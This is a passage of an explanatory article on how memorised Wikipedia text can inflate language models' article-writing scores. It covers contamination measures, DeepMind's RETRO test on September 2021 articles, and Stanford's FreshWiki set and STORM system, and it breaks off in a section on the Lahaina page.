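# Testing language models on Wikipedia articles written after their training cutoff

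## How memorised Wikipedia text raises a writing score

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. One way to measure how well such models write at length is to have them write Wikipedia articles. A tester gives the model a title, and software compares the article it writes with the *reference article*, the page that Wikipedia's volunteer editors wrote on the same subject. However, nearly every model's training data includes Wikipedia. A model that has memorised the reference article can score well by recalling it, so its score is poor evidence that it can research or write. Researchers have therefore tested models on articles that editors created or heavily rewrote after the model's training data ends.

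### The task and the training data

In *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models*, Shao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave a system only a topic and required it to find its own sources and write a whole article in which every sentence cites them. Most earlier versions of the task were easier, because the system wrote only a single paragraph or the tester supplied the outline or the documents. Shao and colleagues also ran a baseline, *direct generation*, which writes from the title alone, without search or documents, and so can draw only on what the model learned in training. For the systems that do search, they removed the reference article from the search results, but the model could still have learned that article in training.

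Shao and colleagues assume that modern language models generally train on Wikipedia. Complete snapshots of the article text, known as dumps, have long been free to download, according to *Wikimedia data for AI* (2024). *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (2023) reports that Meta's LLaMA models trained on dumps from June to August 2022. It also found signs of memorisation in GPT-3 and three LLaMA models on three reading tests built from Wikipedia passages. Many developers no longer publish what they train on, but it is safe to infer that their models trained on Wikipedia too.

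*Memorisation* means that a model has stored training text, or its content, and can reproduce it word for word or in paraphrase. *Contamination* means that the training data includes test material or text that reveals its content. The *stated cutoff* is the date at which a developer says the training data ends. The *effective cutoff* is the date of the Wikipedia version that best matches the model's knowledge, and it may differ from the stated cutoff.

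Researchers use "contamination" in several ways, and *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) found no agreed definition. A broad definition suits article writing. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, lists four kinds of contamination: the test item itself, a paraphrase of it, the document it came from, and later discussion of the test. The Wikipedia counterparts would be the page, a reworded copy, the news stories editors cited, and anything people later wrote from the page. Deleting exact copies from the training data deals only with the first kind, and Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) use this point to argue against deduplication as a solution in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*.

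### Wording, facts and form

A model that writes an article from a title may be using memorised wording from the page, memorised facts, or general knowledge of how such articles are organised, for example that a page on a bridge will have sections on its design, construction and traffic. The model can only have memorised the wording if the page or a copy of it was in the training data. Memorised facts usually come from there too, though some may come from other texts on the same subject. General knowledge of how articles are organised doesn't depend on having seen the page or other texts on its subject, and it is a legitimate part of the skill being tested.

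A model can recall facts that appear in Wikipedia without reproducing Wikipedia's wording. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory, then split samples into single claims and checked them. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2%, and had no evidence either way for the rest. Yet on a separate set of 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, the versions written from memory were worded very differently from Wikipedia's. Their similarity to Wikipedia was 0.256 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives rare words more weight, compared with 0.46 to 0.49 for Grokipedia, xAI's machine-written encyclopedia. The study cannot show that GPT-5-mini got its facts from Wikipedia in particular, but it does show that low textual overlap is not evidence that a model has memorised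 little.

Shao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write outlines from titles alone, for pages that were created or heavily edited after its training data ended. The outlines covered 87.66% of the reference headings when matched by similarity of meaning, but only 34.78% of the people, places and things named in those headings. A model can therefore guess much of the structure of a page it has never seen, but it has more trouble guessing the names.

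### What the scores count

The usual scores measure recall in the statistical sense, meaning the share of the reference that turns up in the generated text. ROUGE is a family of such scores that count shared words or word sequences. With $c_{\text{gen}}(w)$ and $c_{\text{ref}}(w)$ for the number of times a word $w$ occurs in the generated and the reference article, the single-word version is

$$\text{ROUGE-1 recall} = \frac{\sum_w \min\big(c_{\text{gen}}(w),\, c_{\text{ref}}(w)\big)}{\sum_w c_{\text{ref}}(w)}$$

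ROUGE-L replaces the numerator with the length of the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed. Entity recall ignores ordinary words. Software tags the named people, places and things in each text, giving the sets $E_{\text{gen}}$ and $E_{\text{ref}}$, and

$$\text{entity recall} = \frac{|E_{\text{gen}} \cap E_{\text{ref}}|}{|E_{\text{ref}}|}$$

None of these deducts points for extra material. *Hierarchical Memory Organization for Wikipedia Generation* (2025) defends this choice by arguing that no version of an article is definitive, so a system should not lose points for including more than the editors did. That is reasonable, but it also means a system can add anything it has memorised without losing points.

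Suppose a page titled "Karlsund Bridge", invented for this example, contains this 13-word reference sentence with three entities: "Anna Lind designed the Karlsund Bridge, which Erik Dahl opened in May 1931." A model that has memorised the wording repeats the sentence. A model that has memorised only the facts might write "Erik Dahl inaugurated the Karlsund Bridge, a work of Anna Lind, in May 1931." A model that has only the title and a general sense of how such articles are written might write "A local engineer designed the Karlsund Bridge, and an official opened it in the twentieth century."

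| What the model brings | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-L recall | Entity recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored wording | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stored facts, new wording | 77% | 46% | 100% |
| Title and general knowledge | 46% | 46% | 33% |

Reproducing memorised text verbatim raises every score. Paraphrasing it raises entity recall just as much, and raises ROUGE-1 by a fair amount because names and dates also count as words. It doesn't raise ROUGE-L in this example because the paraphrase changes the word order. A single sentence exaggerates these differences, but their direction should hold for whole articles. A tester who checks only for copied phrases will therefore miss paraphrased text and its large effect on entity recall.

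A high ROUGE-L score does not prove memorisation either. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) gave seven models the opening of recent competition problems and compared their continuations with the real endings. With the first 80% of the problem supplied, 13.1% of the continuations reached a ROUGE-L of 0.75 or more because the endings were predictable, even though most of the models could not have trained on the problems.

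### Storing a page and using it

A model may memorise a test item without scoring any better on it. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, measured memorisation and its effect on scores separately. They trained BERT, an early language model that fills in masked words, on Wikipedia text mixed with labelled items from a sentiment test, and held out other items from the same test. *Memorisation* was how much better the model did on the included items than on the held-out ones when it filled in their labels directly. *Exploitation* was the same difference after ordinary training for the task. With 200 copies of each item, memorisation reached 60% and exploitation almost 40%. With 100 copies in a corpus holding ten times as much Wikipedia text, memorisation was 15% and exploitation under 1%. When the copies came early in training, however, exploitation rose as high as 17% and exceeded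 measured memorisation. Memorised items can therefore raise a model's score even when a direct test of memory gives a low result.

These were small models choosing labels, so the percentages do not carry over to article writing, but the distinction does. A system that writes strictly from the documents it has found might have memorised the reference article and hardly use it. However, research systems let the model use its memory. STORM, which Shao and colleagues built, has the model draft an outline from the title alone before it looks at the collected material, so that it uses what it already knows.

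Experiments on translation suggest that a title is a good trigger for recalling a memorised article. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) added translation test items to the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Training on source sentences together with their translations raised the larger model's score on BLEU, a metric similar to ROUGE, by up to 30 points. Training on the translations alone raised scores much less. A Wikipedia dump resembles the first case because it always includes the title with the article. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) reports that changing the named entities in a source sentence consistently lowers the scores of contaminated translation models. Names therefore seem to trigger some of the recall, and most article titles are names.

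Longer texts are harder for a model to recite from memory. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models on copies of a mathematics test and found that the gains shrank as the solutions got longer. The gains also shrank when the models sampled words more randomly. At a sampling temperature of 1, a common setting and the one Shao and colleagues used, the scores of heavily contaminated models fell by a factor of up to 40. A model is therefore unlikely to recall a page of several thousand words verbatim under those conditions. But unlike a mathematics answer, which is either right or wrong, an article earns credit for every name it includes, so a model can still gain points after its wording departs from the original.

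### An example with 100 pages

Suppose each reference article names 20 entities. System A researches a subject and finds 8 of them, an entity recall of 40%. When its model recalls the page, it names 15, or 75%. System B is the better researcher and scores 45% on every page, with no help from memory. If A's model has memorised 30 of the 100 test pages and uses what it stored, A's mean is

$$0.30 \times 75\% + 0.70 \times 40\% = 50.5\%$$

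A finishes 5.5 points ahead of B, although B beats it on each of the 70 pages that A has not memorised. Each page on which A uses its memory adds 0.35 points to its mean, and A needs just over 5 points to pass B, so 15 such pages out of 100 are enough. If A used its memory on only 14 of the 30 pages it has memorised, B would stay ahead.

If both systems run on the same model and both reach 75% on the memorised pages, B still ranks first with a mean of 54%, but its lead shrinks from 5 points to 3.5. Comparing two methods built on one model is therefore safer than comparing different models, though memorisation can still hide part of a real difference.

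### How much Wikipedia text models can reproduce

The 30 pages are an assumption. There are good recent measurements for verbatim text, mostly on OLMo 2, an open model whose training data is public. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested the 32-billion-parameter version on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in the training data and 5,000 from entries dated after it. Given 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a passage, the model reproduced the next 50 exactly for 0.74% of the training passages and for one of the 5,000 later ones. It reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages. Cooper and colleagues used the later passages to derive a false-positive rate of 1.84% for these shorter matches, so about a quarter of them required no memorisation.

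Requiring the model's single most likely continuation to match the original text exactly is a strict test of memorisation. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) used a looser test on a sample of 10,000 Wikipedia passages in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. They counted a passage if the model had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing it with no more than five token edits, which raised the rate from 0.61% to 2.57%. The rate was also higher for larger models.

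These numbers suggest that memorised wording adds little to the score on an average page. This is especially likely in an article-writing test, which supplies only a title, whereas both experiments gave the model text from the page itself. But the numbers don't rule out a large benefit from memorised facts, and OLMo 2 32B is well behind the leading models of late 2026. The closest measurement on a current model concerns research papers. *Priced Guidance* (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 the titles of 849 prominent papers, asked what each one did and found, and had a second model grade the answers from 0 to 100 for meaning rather than wording. The average was 87.9 for papers from November 2025 and 52.6 for those from December. A strong model could presumably earn much of the 52.6 by guessing from the title, and the 35-point drop looks like the contribution of memory. Wikipedia pages might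 show an equally large drop, but this is not known.

### Copies

Models memorise some pages much more than others, and the best-established reason is repetition in the training data. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found that models trained on deduplicated text emitted memorised passages about ten times less often. *Merlin* (2026) summarises later work which found that memorisation grows with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 adds about as much as going from 1 to 10. That work also found that a near-copy counts for about 0.8 of an exact copy. Repeated passes over the same data have a similar effect to extra copies. Larger models need fewer repetitions, according to the literature that *FictionalQA* (2025) reviews.

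Wikipedia has little internal duplication. Lee and colleagues classed 0.39% of the English articles in their dataset as near-duplicates, compared with 13.63% of the items in a news collection. Extra copies of a page come mostly from other websites that republish it and texts that quote it, and popular pages presumably have more copies.

The effect of a few copies is less settled. In the experiments of Schaeffer and colleagues, scores stayed near the uncontaminated level up to 10 copies and jumped at around 100, but their largest model had only 344 million parameters. Kocyigit and colleagues found their 8-billion-parameter model sensitive to a single copy. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that models almost completely forget minor contamination as training continues. Developers can also suppress verbatim memorisation. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model trained with selected tokens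 left out of the training objective. Its ROUGE-L scores on book passages deliberately repeated in the training data stayed at baseline regardless of the number of repetitions. ROUGE-L measures overlap in wording, so a model trained this way might still retain the facts.

### The defence

Testers can seldom inspect the training data or measure what a model has stored, so the practical defence is to pick pages that did not exist when the data was collected. A *post-cutoff article set*, such as the FreshWiki set that Shao and colleagues assembled, consists of articles that editors created or heavily edited after the stated cutoff of the models under test. If the dates are correct, the model has not seen the new text or any facts that first appeared after the cutoff, and it can draw only on its general knowledge and what it learned earlier about the subject. In the 100-page example, System A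 would drop back to 40% and System B would lead with 45%. The method works only if the page is new to the model, and a date alone does not guarantee that. Among the 5,000 later passages that Cooper and colleagues used as controls, their strict 50-token test produced one apparent false alarm, and that passage turned out to contain text from the training data.

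## RETRO's test on 23 articles from September 2021

In December 2021, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described RETRO (Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer) in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*. RETRO is a language model that looks up passages in a very large text collection while it predicts the next words. In an early test on post-cutoff articles, the researchers evaluated it on 23 Wikipedia articles that editors had created or heavily edited in September 2021, and they compared those articles with the training data to look for shared wording.

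Earlier that year, in *Mind the Gap* (2021), Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues had already trained models on news and scientific abstracts from before October 2017 and tested them on texts from 2018 and 2019, partly to avoid contamination. There was also good reason to distrust the existing Wikipedia tests, because *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that GPT-3's training data contained four of them almost in full.

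### Two routes for copied text

RETRO divides a text into chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, it uses BERT to find the passages in its database that are closest in meaning, then uses those passages to help predict the next chunk. Each retrieved passage consists of a matching chunk and the 64 tokens that follow it in the source document.

Because each search also returns the tokens that follow a match, a leaked copy of the test article in the database helps the model a great deal. A search with the fifth chunk finds the copy of that chunk, with the sixth attached. The model has to predict the sixth chunk next, so it only needs to copy it.

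Like any language model, RETRO can also benefit from copied text through its weights (the numbers a model adjusts in training). But retrieval can help even if the model never trained on the copied text. At test time, the database held 1.75 trillion tokens, about four times as many as the model processed in training.

Borgeaud and colleagues tried to close both routes by deleting any training document that shared most of its 13-word sequences with a test document. This rule compares whole documents, so a web page that reprints a few paragraphs of a long article can stay in the training data.

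### Choosing the articles

*Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes the English version of the training collection, MassiveText, which DeepMind gathered in 2020 with a Wikipedia dump from October of that year. RETRO used a multilingual version that included some newer text. One passage it retrieved mentions a best-seller list for the week ending 20 February 2021, which is still several months before the September 2021 articles.

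The researchers picked the articles by hand. Some cover events of that summer, such as Hurricane Ida and the 2021 Afghan protests. Others are new text about older subjects, such as the Dutch town of Cuijk.

New Wikipedia pages can repeat wording from older ones because many pages follow a template. Articles on yearly sports finals, for instance, often use the same sentences with different numbers. Borgeaud and colleagues therefore compared each candidate article with the closest passages in the training data and dropped articles whose chunks overlapped heavily with them. Some template text remained in the articles they kept. For example, the opening of the page on the 2021 All-Ireland football final shares 12 consecutive words with the page on the 2018 final: "final of the All-Ireland Senior Football Championship and the culmination of the".

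This filter removes the pages on which retrieval would help most, including pages where the help is legitimate, so results on this set probably understate how useful retrieval is on a typical new article.

### Measuring the overlap

The same comparison with training passages gave the researchers a way to measure how much a model gains from leaked text. It works in four steps:

1. Split the test text into chunks of at most 64 tokens.
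2. For each chunk, retrieve the 10 closest passages in the training data, each up to 128 tokens long.
3. Find the longest unbroken run of tokens that the chunk shares with any of those passages, and divide its length by the length of the chunk. The result, $r$, is 0 for a chunk that shares nothing and 1 for a chunk that appears there in full.
4. Choose a limit $\alpha$, keep only the chunks with $r \le \alpha$, and compute the model's prediction loss on them. Repeat for other limits.

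The loss is in *bits per byte*. A model gives each token a probability based on the text before it, and a token with probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. A token that the model considered a coin toss costs 1 bit, and one it gave a chance of 1 in 1,024 costs 10. If $B(C)$ is the total cost of the tokens in chunk $C$ and $N(C)$ is the chunk's size in bytes (one byte per letter in plain English text), then

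$$\text{bpb}(\alpha) = \frac{\sum_{C:\, r(C) \le \alpha} B(C)}{\sum_{C:\, r(C) \le \alpha} N(C)}$$

Lower is better. Dividing by bytes rather than tokens allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently.

At $\alpha = 1$ the formula covers the whole test. At $\alpha = 0.125$ it covers only chunks that share at most 8 consecutive tokens with the retrieved training passages. Borgeaud and colleagues regard these chunks as free of local leakage. If a model's loss falls steeply as $\alpha$ rises, the model is benefiting from copied text.

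Later work supports using the longest run. Singh and Kocyigit (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, compared contamination measures across 13 benchmarks and 7 models, and found that the longest matching run generally gave a better signal than all matching runs combined. But $r$ still measures exact wording, so changing a single word in the middle of a copied chunk cuts it to about a half, and a thorough paraphrase may score close to 0.

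### Results on new and old Wikipedia text

Borgeaud and colleagues also tested RETRO on Wikitext103, a standard prediction test introduced in *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (2016). It consists of Wikipedia articles that editors had rated "Good" or "Featured". Borgeaud's team had removed the test's validation and test articles from the Wikipedia part of their training data.

They reported the Wikitext103 scores as *perplexity*, which is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token. Because scores in the two units can't be compared directly, the table also gives the percentage of bits that retrieval saves, calculated from the published scores. "Without" refers to an ordinary model of similar size without retrieval.

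| RETRO's size (parameters) | September 2021, bits per byte: without → with retrieval | Bits saved | Wikitext103, perplexity: without → with retrieval | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 172 million | 0.85 → 0.79 | 7% | 25.62 → 3.32 | 63% |
| 425 million | 0.78 → 0.73 | 6% | 19.29 → 2.96 | 63% |
| 1.5 billion | 0.71 → 0.66 | 7% | 13.98 → 2.53 | 65% |
| 7.5 billion | 0.65 → 0.61 | 6% | 10.65 → 2.22 | 66% |

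Retrieval improved predictions about ten times as much on Wikitext103, the older test, as on the September 2021 articles. Nearly all of the gain on Wikitext103 came from the database. With retrieval switched off, the largest RETRO model had a perplexity of 10.40, about the same as the ordinary model's 10.65.

Leakage may not explain the whole difference. The database was months out of date for the September 2021 articles, so it would have helped less with them even without leakage. New text is also harder to predict in general. Lazaridou and colleagues found that perplexity was up to 16% higher for models trained only on earlier text than for models whose training data included other documents from the test period. The gap grew fastest on proper nouns and numbers.

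A second experiment by Borgeaud and colleagues gives better evidence of the cause. They trained a model only on Wikitext103's training articles, added retrieval, and swapped the database without changing the weights. Perplexity on the validation articles was 21.53 without retrieval and 18.46 with retrieval from Wikipedia, a 5% reduction in bits. It was 18.92 with 1% of MassiveText as the database, 13.54 with 10%, and 3.21 with the full collection, a 62% reduction. Only the database had changed, so its contents must account for the drop.

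Borgeaud and colleagues attribute the very low scores partly to overlap that their deduplication missed. For example, the model retrieved almost all the text of two successive chunks of the article on the actor Daniel Radcliffe from C4, a public collection of web pages, with only small differences in formatting. Deleting the page from the Wikipedia data had left copies elsewhere on the web. A larger database also contains more legitimately useful text, so the experiment doesn't give an exact figure for leakage. But the reduction from Wikipedia alone was close to the 6–7% on the September 2021 articles, which suggests that copied text accounts for most of the 62%.

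The overlap measurement also suggests that leakage helped RETRO on Wikitext103. There, the loss of both RETRO and the ordinary models fell as the limit on overlap with the training data rose, and RETRO's fell more steeply. The September 2021 articles showed almost no overlap. Borgeaud and colleagues nevertheless conclude that leakage explains only "a modest fraction" of RETRO's gains. That is hard to believe for Wikitext103, though it may be true across all their tests.

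### Copying a name or copying a page

The RETRO paper's main evidence that the model does more than copy is that retrieval still helped on chunks sharing no more than 8 consecutive tokens with training passages. Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023) dispute this in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*. They rebuilt the 425-million-parameter version with open data and measured how much retrieval helped on each token. Almost all of the gain came from tokens that also appeared in the retrieved passages. On the remaining tokens, retrieval made predictions slightly worse on average. When five consecutive tokens matched, the loss on the fifth was only 6% of the loss on tokens with no match, so a model can still gain a lot from copying within the 8-token limit.

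The replication used a database about 2.5% the size of DeepMind's, and Norlund and colleagues suggest that larger models might improve more on non-matching tokens. Their result is still a good reason to doubt that RETRO deeply combines retrieved facts with what it learned in training.

A short match is a much weaker reason to doubt the September 2021 set, because it is often not leakage. On the page about the novel *Great Circle*, RETRO was better at predicting the name of the magazine *Publishers Weekly* because the passages it had retrieved, about other books, mentioned the same magazine. On the All-Ireland page, it got the team name Tyrone from a passage about the 2018 final. Nobody had copied the test pages into the database. A system that writes articles is supposed to find names in earlier sources, so a test should not penalise it for doing so.

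The page on the 2020 Summer Paralympics is a less clear case because some of its facts were old, even though its September 2021 wording was new. RETRO retrieved the original dates of the Games from older texts, one of which appears to be an earlier version of the same Wikipedia article, written before the Games.

### Limits of the test

Twenty-three articles is a very small sample, although the test portion of Wikitext103 has only 60, according to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022). The September score pools all the text, so long articles count for more than short ones, which makes the effective sample even smaller. The gain was consistent across four model sizes, but all four were tested on the same articles, so the consistency is little evidence that a different 23 would give the same result.

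The test also measures prediction, which is much easier than writing an article because the model is given the real article up to each word it predicts. In experiments by Lazaridou and colleagues, perplexity on words that had newly become common in the news was about 695 at a word's first appearance in a document, but 76 at its second if the first was still in the model's context. A system that starts from a title has to find such words itself. RETRO's scores therefore don't measure how much memorisation would add to a generated article's ROUGE or entity recall.

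The scores are now of historical interest. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) applies the same kind of measurement to 80 models on newly published text, with 500 samples in each of 14 categories. On English encyclopedia articles in its July 2026 data, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored the equivalent of 0.61 bits per byte without retrieval. The largest RETRO model reached that figure only with its retrieval database, but it was tested on different articles, so the comparison is only a rough guide to progress.

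The overlap check is still useful, but it requires the training data. Only DeepMind had RETRO's training data, and Shao, He and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* that this makes work based on RETRO hard to replicate. Searching such a large collection is now fast: the system described in *OLMoTrace* (2025) finds verbatim matches between a model's answer and trillions of training tokens in about 4.5 seconds. But it needs the full training data, which outside testers of closed models don't have.

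## FreshWiki and the choice of heavily edited articles

In February 2024, Shao and colleagues at Stanford University applied the defence that DeepMind tried with RETRO to the harder task of writing a whole article from its title. They built their test set, FreshWiki, from English pages that were heavily edited after the tested models' cutoff. Other researchers have since reused it and built newer versions. But a heavily edited page isn't necessarily a new one, and some FreshWiki topics are much older than the cutoff.

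### Building the set

The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, publishes rankings of pages by number of edits. Shao and colleagues took the top 100 English pages for each of the 20 months from February 2022 to September 2023. They used the original GPT-4 to write the articles in their experiments. OpenAI put that model's training cutoff at September 2021, about five months before the first list.

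They then removed three kinds of page:

- pages below "B-class" on Wikipedia's quality scale, according to ORES, a Wikimedia program that grades articles automatically
- pages that are only lists
- pages without subsections

The researchers kept the plain text of the remaining pages and discarded tables and images. Twenty lists of 100 could hold 2,000 pages, but a page can appear on several lists and many fail the filters. Fewer than 1,000 articles remain, according to *FreshWiki Dataset*, the page where the researchers' laboratory, Stanford OVAL, distributes the set. The laboratory also released the code that builds the set so that others can repeat the process for later months as new models appear.

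Shao and colleagues chose heavily edited pages rather than selecting by creation date because most Wikipedia articles are stubs (pages of a few sentences) or otherwise poor when they first appear. As a reference article, a stub contains so little to recall that a system that writes 2,000 good words about the subject would get almost the same recall score as one that writes 200. Only about 3% of Wikipedia's pages reach B-class, usually after many edits. The researchers also traced how the number of references in an article grows as editors work on it. The finished articles in their experiments cite 90 sources on average.

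The drawback of this choice is that an edit count is a poor measure of how much of the text is new. An edit is one saved change, which may add a section, move a comma or undo vandalism. The ranking that Shao and colleagues used also includes edits by automated accounts. *Wikimedia data for AI* describes FreshWiki's articles as "written largely after" a cutoff date. That is probably true of most of them, but the selection rule doesn't require it.

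For the experiments, the researchers randomly selected 100 articles from those of at most 3,000 words, because they had limited the systems' output to about that length. The selected articles average 2,159 words and 15.8 headings at all levels. The length limit may have unintentionally made the sample fresher, since pages on long-established subjects such as countries and presidents tend to be longer.

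### STORM and its competitors

The system under test, STORM, researches a topic before writing about it. It works in four steps:

1. The model lists subjects related to the topic, and the software fetches the tables of contents of their Wikipedia pages. From these, the model makes up five imaginary editors with different interests in the topic, and the software adds one who covers the basic facts.
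2. The model plays each editor in turn, asking questions of an "expert" whom it also plays. The expert answers from web search results. Each conversation has at most five rounds.
3. The model drafts an outline from the title alone, then revises it using the conversations.
4. For each section, the software picks the collected documents closest in meaning to the section's headings, and the model writes the section from them. It then removes repetition and adds an introduction.

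STORM collects about 100 different sources per article. In *STORM*, a review for Wikipedia's community newspaper *The Signpost*, Bayer reports that one of the researchers estimated the model and search fees at about 84 cents per article.

Shao and colleagues compared STORM with three simpler systems. The first, direct generation, uses no search. The second, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), searches for the topic and writes from the results. The third, outline-driven RAG, makes its outline the same way as RAG, but then searches again for each section title and writes one section at a time. GPT-4 wrote the final articles for all of them.

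### Scores for whole articles

The table gives the scores as percentages. The last row is a version of STORM that writes the article from all the material from the conversations, but without an outline.

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Entity recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 25.62 | 12.63 | 5.08 |
| RAG | 28.52 | 13.18 | 7.57 |
| Outline-driven RAG | 44.26 | 16.51 | 12.57 |
| STORM | 45.82 | 16.70 | 14.10 |
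| STORM without an outline | 26.77 | 12.77 | 7.39 |

STORM beats direct generation by 20 points on ROUGE-1 and has nearly three times its entity recall. Research alone doesn't seem to explain the gap, because STORM without an outline (last row) has the same research to draw on and scores only about one point more than direct generation on ROUGE-1. The two systems with high scores are the ones that write section by section. They probably produce longer articles, which have more chances to match the reference. The gap between STORM and direct generation therefore doesn't measure how much information the model lacked before it searched.

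The 5.08% entity recall of direct generation is the figure most relevant to memorisation. Without search, GPT-4 supplied about one in twenty of the names in the reference articles, and it could have inferred some of those from the title. For instance, a model can name the Australian Football League in an article on the 2022 AFL Grand Final without having memorised the page. So GPT-4 can't have been reproducing these pages from memory on any large scale. However, the figure is an average, so memory could still have helped a lot on a few pages. Ten pages at 30% and ninety at 2.3% would also average about 5%.

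STORM's lead over outline-driven RAG is much smaller, at 1.56 points on ROUGE-1 and 1.53 on entity recall. Only the lead on entity recall is statistically significant. Leftover memorisation could affect differences this small if one system uses the model's memory more than the other.

### Scores for outlines

Shao and colleagues also scored the outlines, since a good outline shows that a system has identified what the topic involves. They used heading entity recall, which applies entity recall to the headings alone, and a new score called *heading soft recall*.

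Soft recall gives credit for headings that are close in meaning. A page may have a section called "Aftermath" where the outline has "Consequences", and an exact comparison would count that as a miss. A small language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each heading into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two such lists is 1 for identical headings and near 0 for unrelated ones. For a list $A$ of $K$ headings, each heading gets a weight, and the sum of the weights is the list's soft size:

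$$\text{count}(A_i) = \frac{1}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \text{Sim}(A_i, A_j)}, \qquad \text{card}(A) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \text{count}(A_i)$$

The sum includes the heading's similarity to itself, which is 1. A heading unlike all the others therefore has a weight of 1, and two identical headings have a weight of one half each, so that together they count once. Write $G$ for the headings of the reference article, $P$ for those of the generated outline, and $G \cup P$ for both lists together. Then

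$$\text{heading soft recall} = \frac{\text{card}(G) + \text{card}(P) - \text{card}(G \cup P)}{\text{card}(G)}$$

Suppose the reference has the headings "Damage" and "Repairs", the outline has "Damage" and "History", and different headings have a similarity of 0. Each list has a soft size of 2. The combined list has a soft size of 3, because "Damage" appears twice but counts once. The recall is (2 + 2 − 3) / 2, or 50%, which is correct because the outline has one of the reference's two headings.

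Real headings are rarely so unrelated, and this inflates the score. Suppose the reference and the outline have 16 headings each, close to the average in the experiments, and that any two of the 32 headings have a similarity of 0.2. Nothing in the outline matches anything in the reference better than it matches everything else. Then

$$\text{card}(G) = \text{card}(P) = \frac{16}{1 + 15 \times 0.2} = 4, \qquad \text{card}(G \cup P) = \frac{32}{1 + 31 \times 0.2} \approx 4.44$$

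and the recall is (4 + 4 − 4.44) / 4, or 89%. An outline with 40 equally unmatched headings would score 97%. The value of 0.2 is an assumption, but even at 0.1 the 16-heading outline would score 78%. A high score is therefore possible without a single good match, and a longer outline has an advantage.

| Outline from | GPT-3.5: soft recall | GPT-3.5: entity recall | GPT-4: soft recall | GPT-4: entity recall |
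|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 80.23 | 32.39 | 87.66 | 34.78 |
| RAG | 73.59 | 33.85 | 89.55 | 42.38 |
| STORM | 86.26 | 40.52 | 92.73 | 45.91 |

GPT-4's soft recall from the title alone is only five points below its score with STORM. The arithmetic above is one reason to doubt that leakage explains this small gap. The other is that Wikipedia's headings are conventional. GPT-4 trained on many older pages about tropical storms, so it could outline the page on Typhoon Hinnamnor of 2022 without having heard of that storm.

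Scoring an outline against the wrong page could be a simple way to tell the two explanations apart. FreshWiki also includes Cyclone Batsirai, another 2022 storm. If the outline for Hinnamnor scored about as well against the Batsirai page, the score would reflect general knowledge of storm articles. Shao and colleagues do not report this check.

The results for GPT-3.5 also suggest that soft recall rewards conventional headings. When the researchers gave the model search results, its soft recall fell from 80.23% to 73.59%, while its heading entity recall rose slightly. They attributed the fall to the weaker model's trouble with disorganised material. That may be right, but outlines written from the title alone still scored higher on soft recall than outlines written with information about the topic.

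A model is less likely to score well on heading entity recall just by using conventional headings. But GPT-4's score of 34.78% without search doesn't show leakage either, because many of the names in headings are already in the title or easy to guess from it. For example, a model can guess headings for Japan and South Korea from the fact that a typhoon struck East Asia.

### What Wikipedia editors thought

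All these scores depend on overlap with the reference article. Shao and colleagues therefore also asked ten experienced Wikipedia editors to judge articles on 20 randomly chosen topics. For each topic, two editors compared STORM's article with the one from outline-driven RAG. Of the 40 judgements, 26 favoured STORM and 14 favoured outline-driven RAG. If the editors had no preference and the judgements were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time.

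The editors rated five qualities on scales from 1 to 7. Only organisation differed significantly, with a mean of 4.00 for STORM and 3.25 for the other system. For coverage, the quality closest to entity recall, the means were 4.00 and 3.58. The editors often disagreed, scoring between 0.22 and 0.39 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They found STORM's articles less informative than the real pages. Seven of the ten complained of an emotional or partisan tone, and one editor counted 17 uses of the word "significant" in the article on Lahaina, Hawaii.

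The editors' ratings are useful here because a system can't raise its ratings merely by repeating the names in the reference article. But memory could still influence the ratings, since a model that remembers the facts about a topic can write a fuller article, which a careful reader will prefer.

The researchers also had another language model, Prometheus, grade the articles from 1 to 5. For coverage, it gave STORM 4.88 and direct generation 4.16, although the directly generated articles contained only 5% of the names in the reference articles. Prometheus graded without the reference articles, which were too long to fit in its input. It apparently gave high grades to articles that looked complete, so its grades are weak evidence of how much information a system has or can find.

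### Lahaina and LK-99

In August 2023, a wildfire destroyed about 80% of Lahaina, a town on the island of Maui, and killed 102 people. Editors then worked on the town's Wikipedia page so heavily that it was included in FreshWiki, even though the page had existed for many years.

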